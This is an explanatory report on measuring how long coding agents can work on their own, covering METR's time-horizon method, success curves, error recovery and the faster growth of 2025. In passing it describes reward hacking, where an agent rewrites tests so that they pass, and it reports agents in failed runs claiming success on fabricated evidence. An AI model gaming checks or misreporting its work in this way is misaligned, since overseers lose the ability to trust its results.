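# How long coding agents can work on their own: the evidence from 2025 to 2026

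## What it means for a coding agent to work on its own for a long time

A coding agent is a large language model that works on software in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result and picks the next command until the job is finished or something stops it. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unlike a chatbot that prints code for a person to copy, a coding agent opens and changes the files and runs the program itself, so a person can give it a job and leave it to work unattended.

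It is harder than it looks to say how big a job a coding agent can do on its own, and for how long it can work. One company may report that its agent ran for thirty hours, while a research group reports that a model can handle five-hour tasks. The thirty-hour run may well be the smaller achievement, because the first number measures how long the agent ran and the second measures the size of the task.

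### The loop on one small bug

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, describes a session that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first runs the project's tests, and three fail. It reads auth.ts and its test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, so the model writes a short closing message to the user instead of another command, and the loop ends.

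The first edit often doesn't fully work. Suppose two tests pass but the third stops with a new error, because the code receives an expiry time in seconds instead of milliseconds. The error message becomes part of the text the model reads next. The model corrects the unit and runs the tests again. A job that takes four thousand rounds of editing and testing has the same structure.

The model only produces text. The program around it is the scaffold, which many developers call a harness. UT Austin's slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, divide each step among three layers: the model chooses the step, the scaffold checks it against the user's rules and passes it on, and the operating system runs the tests.

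The scaffold also supplies the memory. The software developer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a language model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold must resend the whole history each time. That history keeps growing, but a model can process only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), a single request can lead to hundreds of commands and fill the window. Codex then compacts the history, replacing the full record with a much shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way. This hardly matters for a ten-minute fix, but on a job of many hours, an instruction such as "leave the public interface alone" can be lost halfway through. Anthropic therefore advises users to keep standing rules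 in a file that the scaffold sends with every request.

It is less clear how much a sophisticated scaffold adds. Willison reckons that a few dozen lines of code are enough for a simple one. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks in one scaffold and 45% in another, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 19% to 40%, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold. But *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, found that neither commercial product beat METR's default scaffolds, one of which simply takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Perhaps a bad match between model and scaffold lowers scores a lot and refinement beyond a decent match adds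 little, though METR's check covered only two models.

Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, while Anthropic's guide counts each pass through the loop as a turn. The login repair was therefore one turn by Bolin's definition and four by Anthropic's. From here on, this report uses Bolin's definition, which is more useful for questions of independence because it covers the agent's work between two human inputs.

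### Difficulty, run time, interventions and success

An invented example helps separate four quantities that people often confuse. A developer asks an agent to move a billing program from one date library to another. A competent programmer who had never seen the project would need five hours. The agent takes 40 minutes and stops once, to ask which time zone the invoices use.

On Friday evening the developer gives the same agent a vaguer request, to make the test suite faster, and goes home. The suite takes 50 minutes to run. The agent changes a setting, runs the suite, sees no clear improvement, changes another setting and runs it again. After 36 runs over 30 hours, it has produced a two-line change that a person could have made in 20 minutes.

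The weekend run looks more impressive if we measure elapsed time or the absence of human help, but it replaced only a fifteenth as much human work as the billing job. Neither episode is enough to estimate a success rate. To estimate one for the billing job, the developer would have to start it afresh several times. If seven out of ten attempts produced a working program, the agent's success rate would be about 70%.

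METR's best-known measurements express the difficulty of a task as the number of hours a person would need to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds. The human hours are also those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would need fewer.

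Hours spent on unrelated pieces of work also don't add up to a long task. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could be divided among many people. By the same logic, an agent can work for days on a queue of small repairs without doing a long task.

Run time depends not only on the agent's ability but also on the speed of the computers that serve the model, how long the tests take, and how much the agent has to wait. Open-ended requests also lengthen a run. Anthropic recommends a spending limit because a prompt like "improve this codebase" can keep the agent working for a long time.

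The number of interventions, meaning human corrections, answers and takeovers, depends partly on settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The same model on the same job could therefore interrupt its user dozens of times or never. Human work also doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the number of interventions. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

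An agent's success rate is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeatedly gives an agent the same kind of task might therefore see it succeed almost always or almost never, even if its overall success rate is 50%. The success rate a user needs also depends on the work. Kwa thinks that some tasks, where errors have serious consequences or are hard to spot, need a rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

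### How researchers keep score

Researchers compare success rates by counting how many tasks each system completes from a fixed set, called a benchmark. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein said that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first and improve until it reaches saturation, where the best models solve nearly everything apart from faulty tasks and the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. When a task is described as "five hours long", that figure comes from a human baseline, which is the measured time that skilled people took to complete the same task.

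Most coding benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, meaning that a program can quickly check whether the agent succeeded, for instance by running tests. Rein gives creative fiction as an example of a task that isn't verifiable, since it is hard to write code that recognises a good story. Automatic checking is vulnerable to reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scorer without doing the intended task. For example, an agent that could not repair auth.ts might rewrite the three tests so that they pass whatever the code does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR altered or removed some tasks because they were easy to exploit in this way. METR staff also review suspicious runs by hand.

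A different sample of tasks would have given a different estimate, so estimates come with a confidence interval, the range of values that remain plausible given the limited data. These intervals can be very wide for coding agents. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, would succeed half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. When intervals are this wide, a 10% lead of one model over another is too small to be meaningful.

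### Why long tasks are harder

Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step makes the whole job fail. The chance of finishing the job is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, a job of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time, a job of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a job of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to get the length H at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

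H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. With 99.5% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing about 138 steps, and with 99.9%, about 693. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible job ten times longer.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to human working time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If the risk of failure is the same for every minute a task would take a person, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should then be about a third of its half-life. METR's original measurements, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at between a quarter and a sixth. The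 model therefore gets the general shape of the decline right but overestimates how reliable agents are on shorter tasks.

The same kind of step can get harder as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best in that test, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 steps. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, later answers got worse still, as if the models were imitating the errors. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before they answer.

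In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) ran a cleaner comparison on chains of simple arithmetic. A small reasoning model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the same steps began a chain of 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the gap. We can't infer much about the size of the effect in a leading coding agent from synthetic arithmetic on a small model, but the result shows that p in the formula can change with n.

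It is still unclear whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it gets deeper into a real task. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found a declining rate for every model. Ruiqi Zhao has since proved that success curves of this kind cannot establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. If half of all tasks carry a 5% risk of failure per human hour and the other half 50%, average success on one-hour tasks is 72.5%. A 27.5% hourly risk on every task would give 4% success on ten-hour tasks. The mixture gives 30%, nearly all of it from the easy half, so the curve flattens even though the risk within each task stays constant.

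### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula also treats every mistake as fatal, which is wrong for coding agents. In the login example, confusing seconds with milliseconds added only one more pass through the loop. Mistakes in software are unusually easy to recover from. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) points out that a type error, a failed assertion and a timeout each need a different repair, and the agent can see from its environment which one it faces.

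An agent is much more likely to finish a long task if it can fix its own mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps and never recovers has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the chance rises to about 90%. Agents got better at this early on. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for their 2025 paper and saw that newer models adapted to mistakes, while a GPT-4 model from 2023 tended to repeat the action that had failed.

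Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,794 runs step by step. Of the successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Warning signs appeared about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, but agents acted on at least one of them in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

The failed runs usually went wrong early, with the decisive error at about step 7 of 27 and no visible sign of it until around step 16. In one failed run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder, the command failed silently, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before an error message appeared at step 23. Once recovery was no longer possible, 82% of failed runs continued without progress. In 26% of failed runs, the agent reported success based on fabricated evidence. The annotators identified the decisive errors in hindsight, and all seven models date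 from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

Newer agents still make silent mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on long jobs across several desktop applications. Mistakes of planning and judgment triggered no error message and spread for a median of 17 steps, and 60% of them surfaced only at the last step. The strongest agents, put back into their own failing runs without a hint, rescued fewer than a quarter of them. Coding agents should do better on ordinary bugs because they have compilers and tests, which desktop work lacks. Tests offer much less protection against a misread request, because an agent that misunderstands the job early on can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and they will pass.

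## March 2025: measuring agents by the length of human work

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the length at which an agent starts to fail can serve as a measure of its ability. METR published a way to calculate it in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a suite of 170 tasks, ran 13 AI models on the same tasks, and estimated for each model the task length at which it would succeed half the time. They called this length the 50% time horizon. (The paper also circulates with "Long Software Tasks" in its title.)

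"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" proposed a scale intended to cover many years of progress. The tasks in a benchmark usually have similar difficulty, as co-author David Rein explained in his AXRP interview. Once models saturate a benchmark, researchers have to move to a harder one, and a 90% score on the old benchmark can't be compared directly with a 30% score on the new one. Minutes of human work can serve as a common unit, provided that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

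### Tasks from one second to 30 hours

Most of the tasks (97) came from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and about 30 hours. Seven more came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research problems in machine learning that METR designed to take an expert about eight hours each. One of these is to restore a neural network's scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words. The other 66 were Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps that take people one to 30 seconds.

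A typical SWAA question is to pick the shell script from four files: run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. People answer it in three seconds. In a medium-length task of 56 minutes, the agent gets data files in one format and examples of the same data in another, works out the conversion rules, and writes a program that applies them. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent has to rewrite parts of it for a graphics processor, keep all its functions, and aim to make it thirty times faster. Kwa and colleagues judged that a task must take at least about an hour to be a worthwhile project of its own.

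The researchers added the SWAA questions because their first attempt, which used only HCAST and RE-Bench, could not measure models from before 2023. GPT-3, from 2020, fails every task that takes a person more than a minute. With only two models from 2023 and a handful from 2024, the estimated growth rate depended heavily on which years they included. The SWAA questions take a person a few seconds each, which let the researchers extend the record back to GPT-2, from 2019. They wrote the questions before seeing how any model answered, which made it harder to pick ones that would produce a neat trend.

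A program scores every task, and the instructions contain nearly everything a newcomer needs. Ordinary work is messier, and agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite than their length would predict.

### Timing the people

The task lengths are based on more than 800 timed attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, without AI tools. METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for success and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions.

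When several people completed a task, the researchers took the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of n numbers multiplied together. If two people need an hour each and a third needs eight hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is three hours and 20 minutes. Rein explains that some people take many times longer than others, and one slow attempt shouldn't dominate the estimate.

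Experts succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and the average times leave out the failures. That probably makes some tasks look shorter than they should, since a task that half the experts fail is harder than the successful times alone would indicate. Rein said METR would need many more attempts per task to make proper use of the failures. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no successful timed attempt and estimated the length themselves. The eight-hour length for RE-Bench tasks is also a convention. Those tasks had no set end point and people did as well as they could, so an agent had to match the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

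Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, objected to timing only people who can already do a task. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation for someone who has learned how. The equation seems harder, but both tasks count as equally long. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models already answered science questions at doctoral level while failing at simple errands, and he thinks length comes closer to the number of actions a task requires. This makes sense for a study of agents, which rarely lack book knowledge. But it also means a model could get much better at short, difficult problems without much change in its time horizon.

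On METR's tasks, models tended to succeed less often on tasks that took humans longer. The correlation between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate was −0.91, stronger than the average correlation between two models' results (0.73). According to METR's blog post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took humans under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours.

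Individual tasks can still break the pattern. In one, the agent had to find a fact in "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of folders. The researchers made a second version with meaningless file names and no mention of the report's title. Baseliners took 53 minutes on the second version instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

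### From repeated runs to a curve

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Most used a simple scaffold that let them run Python and shell commands. OpenAI's o1 handled tools badly, so it used a different scaffold, which had the model propose six commands and rate them, then ran the highest-rated one. GPT-2's context window was too short for a scaffold, so the researchers scored it as zero on all HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. GPT-3, a far more capable model, had scored zero on those tasks.

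The researchers counted every run as either a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, a run succeeded only if it reached the human level. When they used the graded scores directly, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They considered that version too generous, because an agent can average half marks more easily than it can reach the human level in half its runs.

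The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results. It gives the probability p that the model completes a task that takes people a time t:

p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. h and β are the values that make the curve match the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. When a task has length h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the steepness of the decline. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by e^β. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%.

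An agent that succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at similar ones. The suite contains families of such tasks, such as crosswords with different grid sizes. Each task in a family of n therefore counts 1/√n as much as a standalone task, so nine variants of one puzzle together count as much as three standalone tasks.

The method adapts item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers use to score exams. Test designers estimate a question's difficulty from test takers' answers. Kwa and colleagues instead based a task's difficulty on how long humans took to complete it, so the calculation gives a model's ability directly in minutes, and a model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models they tested.

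### The calculation for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and METR tested it with the same method. OpenAI published the first estimate of the model's 50% horizon at release, about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 5 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR's own figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

These two numbers determine the whole curve. At 80% there are four successes for every failure, so the logarithm of the odds is ln 4, or 1.386. From 25 minutes to 137 is 2.45 doublings. The slope is therefore

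β = ln 4 / log₂(137/25) = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.56

An eight-hour task, at 480 minutes, lies log₂(480/137) ≈ 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The predicted success rate is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.56 × 1.81)) ≈ 26%

The same curve predicts that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, would complete about 66% of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Under Ord's half-life model, it would complete only 9% of the eight-hour tasks.

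GPT-5's slope is typical. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original suite. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which matches the ratio in the original paper.

But the 80% horizon is very uncertain. The thread *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gives a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes. If the 50% horizon stays at 137 minutes, an 80% horizon of 8 minutes would raise the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks to 35%, and one of 65 minutes would lower it to 9%. The two horizons come from the same runs, so they wouldn't vary this independently, but a prediction far from the 50% point is still much less reliable than the 50% horizon itself.

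The other end of the curve has the same problem. The fitted curve implies that GPT-5 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require a large number of very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result.

### A doubling every seven months

The table lists the 50% horizons of the main models in the original study. The values for the three oldest come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course website that reproduces METR's data.

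| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4, November version | November 2023 | 8.6 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
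| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues estimated the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on this plot means a constant doubling time, which they estimated at 212 days, or about seven months. The earliest and latest models in the table give nearly the same result. Between their releases, the horizon grew from 2.4 seconds to 59 minutes, which is 10.5 doublings in 2,202 days, or 209 days per doubling. The estimate was 207 days in a later revision of the paper that added OpenAI's o3.

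The 95% interval for the doubling time was 171 to 249 days. The researchers obtained it by resampling their data at random 10,000 times, first the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs. This interval is proportionally narrower than the interval for any one model's horizon. For example, METR later estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the original suite at 56 minutes, with a range from 28 to 94. The trend is more certain because the models largely share the same errors. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model's horizon is overestimated, which shifts the whole trend line upwards but leaves its slope nearly unchanged.

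The choice of 50% hardly affected the growth rate either. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days, although they were much shorter, at about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The early part of the line is less reliable because the horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come almost entirely from the SWAA questions, which a model answers directly, without commands or error messages. Some are multiple-choice, with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. The success rates also jump at about one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. To check whether the seven-month doubling time depended on these questions, the researchers fitted a line to HCAST and RE-Bench alone, with models from 2023 onwards, and got 191 days. The agent tasks alone therefore support a similar rate, but over two years instead of six. The models from 2024 and early 2025 seemed to be improving faster than the long-run line,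 though there were too few to rule out chance.

Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves. The exponential curve, in which the horizon multiplies by the same factor each year, fitted very well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes each year, fitted badly. A straight line from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would put GPT-3.5 at about half an hour, some fifty times its measured horizon. A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date, also fitted poorly.

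The data from 2019 to 2025 fit an exponential better than the simple alternatives, but they give little indication of whether or when growth will speed up or slow down. The start of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in the early data would produce wildly different estimates of where the curve levels off. The researchers also considered a curve whose growth rate itself increases, but it has more adjustable parameters, and with only 12 leading models they expected it to fit noise. They do think growth must eventually become faster than exponential if AI ever matches experts on tasks of every length, because its horizon would then be infinite.

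### The check on SWE-bench Verified

METR had chosen its own tasks, so Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that others had built. It consists of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects such as Django, a framework for building websites. Annotators had sorted the tasks by how long they thought an engineer would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours. The researchers converted each range to a single time, such as 3.9 minutes for the shortest and two hours for the third, and fitted the same curves to the published results of six models.

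On SWE-bench Verified, the horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 104 days for the models of 2024 on METR's own tasks. The weaker models accounted for much of the difference. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, whereas o1 had a slightly longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes compared with 39.

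The researchers suspected the time estimates. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, but METR's baseliners started without that familiarity. Four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group took the baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes instead of the assumed 3.9. Two tasks from the group of one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected. If the easy tasks take much longer than their labels indicate, the weak models that can do only easy tasks have longer horizons than calculated, and the horizon rises less steeply from weaker to stronger models.

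This explanation is plausible but rests on six tasks. The check supports exponential growth on real software issues but doesn't confirm the seven-month doubling time. It also shows how much a growth rate can change when the human times come from a different procedure.

### What a two-hour horizon means

GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours refers to the time a person needs for the work, not how long the agent runs, and it doesn't apply to everything a person can do in two hours. METR's follow-up on other domains applied the same curve to published benchmarks, often with rough estimates of human time. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of early to mid 2025 had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more. On benchmarks where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

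A time horizon is meaningful only where the time a task takes humans is a good guide to whether the model will fail at it, and for some kinds of work it isn't. METR found that when models answer questions about videos, the length of the video makes little difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. o1's success on freelance programming jobs also didn't depend significantly on how much the client paid.

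Even for software, the two hours refer to the time needed by someone new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real issues from one of METR's own repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. One issue required simple comments in ten Python files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, a contractor needed about an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 runs. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish two hours of contractor work in about 7 to 24 minutes. The range is rough because only four issues had both times, but a company that takes "two hours" to mean its own senior engineer's time will greatly overestimate what the models can do.

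A 50% horizon is also an average over tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts would probably not solve them. Retrying would therefore probably help less than if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, in which case three attempts would solve 87.5% of the tasks. According to OpenAI's account of the evaluation, METR found at least seven tasks in the suite that GPT-5 never completed and was confident that the failures reflected real limits of the model, not faults in the tests.

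Finally, the hours must all be spent on a single task. An agent that solves 900 of 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems may still be unable to complete a six-month project, because a mistake in one problem doesn't affect the next, as it can in a project. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that someone can understand only if they remember what they have already tried.

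## April 2025 to January 2026: growth faster than the long-run trend

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached a horizon of nearly five hours. The best horizon in February was just under an hour, set by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a seven-month doubling time would have raised it to only about 2 hours 15 minutes by late November. The table lists the 50% horizons, in minutes, that METR reported in January 2026 for the year's leading models, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column comes from a revised task suite.

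| Model | Release (2025) | Original suite (TH1) | Revised suite (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 (48–235) | not rerun |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 (81–411) | not rerun |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

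On the original suite, the horizon grew fivefold in nine months, doubling about every 115 days. Most of the growth beyond the long-run trend came in two jumps. First, the horizon rose by two thirds in the seven weeks between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. It then nearly doubled over the next seven months, slightly slower than the long-run rate. The second jump came with Opus 4.5, which was released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and added another two thirds.

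No single result proves that the pace had changed. The interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 110 minutes, below what the old trend predicted. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes, fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time and was compatible with both. Leaving out seven tasks that looked faulty raised the estimate by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. But it raised GPT-5's horizon by the same percentage, so the relative gap between the two models stayed about the same.

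### A larger suite and a steeper line

By autumn 2025, METR was short of hard tasks. Most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, and the best models could already complete many of them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks, removed 15 tasks, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

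The additional long tasks give a strong model more chances to fail, which makes it easier to locate the point where its success rate crosses 50%. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But people had completed only five of the 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

METR also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To compare the two, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78 and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, and each model's horizon was nearly the same in both. METR therefore attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to chance differences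 between runs.

The revision shortened the horizons of older models and lengthened those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and the November version from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214. Opus 4.5, released 32 months after the first GPT-4, had a horizon 54 times as long on the original suite and 91 times as long on the revised one.

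The effect on the growth rate depends on the starting year. A doubling time of d days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/d) each year.

| Models included | Doubling time, TH1 | Growth per year | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times | 89 days | 17 times |

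The first row is the same for both suites partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and models that old have a lot of influence on the slope. The starting year matters more than the suite. Over two years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies a horizon by 13, and growth of 17 times a year multiplies it by about 300.

The revised doubling time since 2023 is just inside the original suite's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the interval reflects how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR gives no interval for the growth rate since 2024.

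The January figures also contain a mistake that METR corrected in March. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, explains that its calculation penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve was a little too shallow. This inflated the horizons of strong models, by up to about a fifth for the most recent ones, and tended to lower those of weak models. The error therefore slightly exaggerated the growth. Reducing Opus 4.5's horizon by a fifth removes about a third of a doubling, out of roughly six and a half since the first GPT-4.

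### The case that the tasks produced the speed-up

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay from December 2025, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Nearly all the leading models of 2025 had horizons in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and on none at tasks of two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests. Training a model on more contests of this kind could raise its horizon a lot without making it better at long tasks in general. The essay argues that companies train on cybersecurity and machine learning for their own reasons, and that METR's suite happens to be full of both. It doesn't accuse any company of doing so to look good on METR's chart.

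Small differences in score also turn into large differences in horizon. One commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 scored about 66%, 70% and 75% on the whole suite. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the horizon tripled while the score rose by about nine percentage points.

The essay's additional suggestion that the S-shaped curve itself might have produced the exponential trend didn't hold up. A METR employee tried a different curve and still got exponential growth. A reader who estimated each horizon only from tasks of about that length got a similar trend with wider intervals.

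When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, most models' horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the growth of 2025. Targeted training is harder to rule out, because the private tasks cover similar topics to the public ones. Kwa, writing for METR, notes that developers can train on anything a program can grade, so a benchmark avoids overstating real-world ability only if its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own training tasks.

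The estimated lengths of the long tasks are another weak point. Errors that all the models share hardly change the growth rate, but errors confined to long tasks affect only the newest models, because only they can do those tasks. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could have misjudged the 2025 acceleration in this way. METR estimates that about 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, and that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. A rough correction for this noise barely changed the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. It could lower the last point in the series, but it can't explain the jump to o3.

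### Growth on other benchmarks

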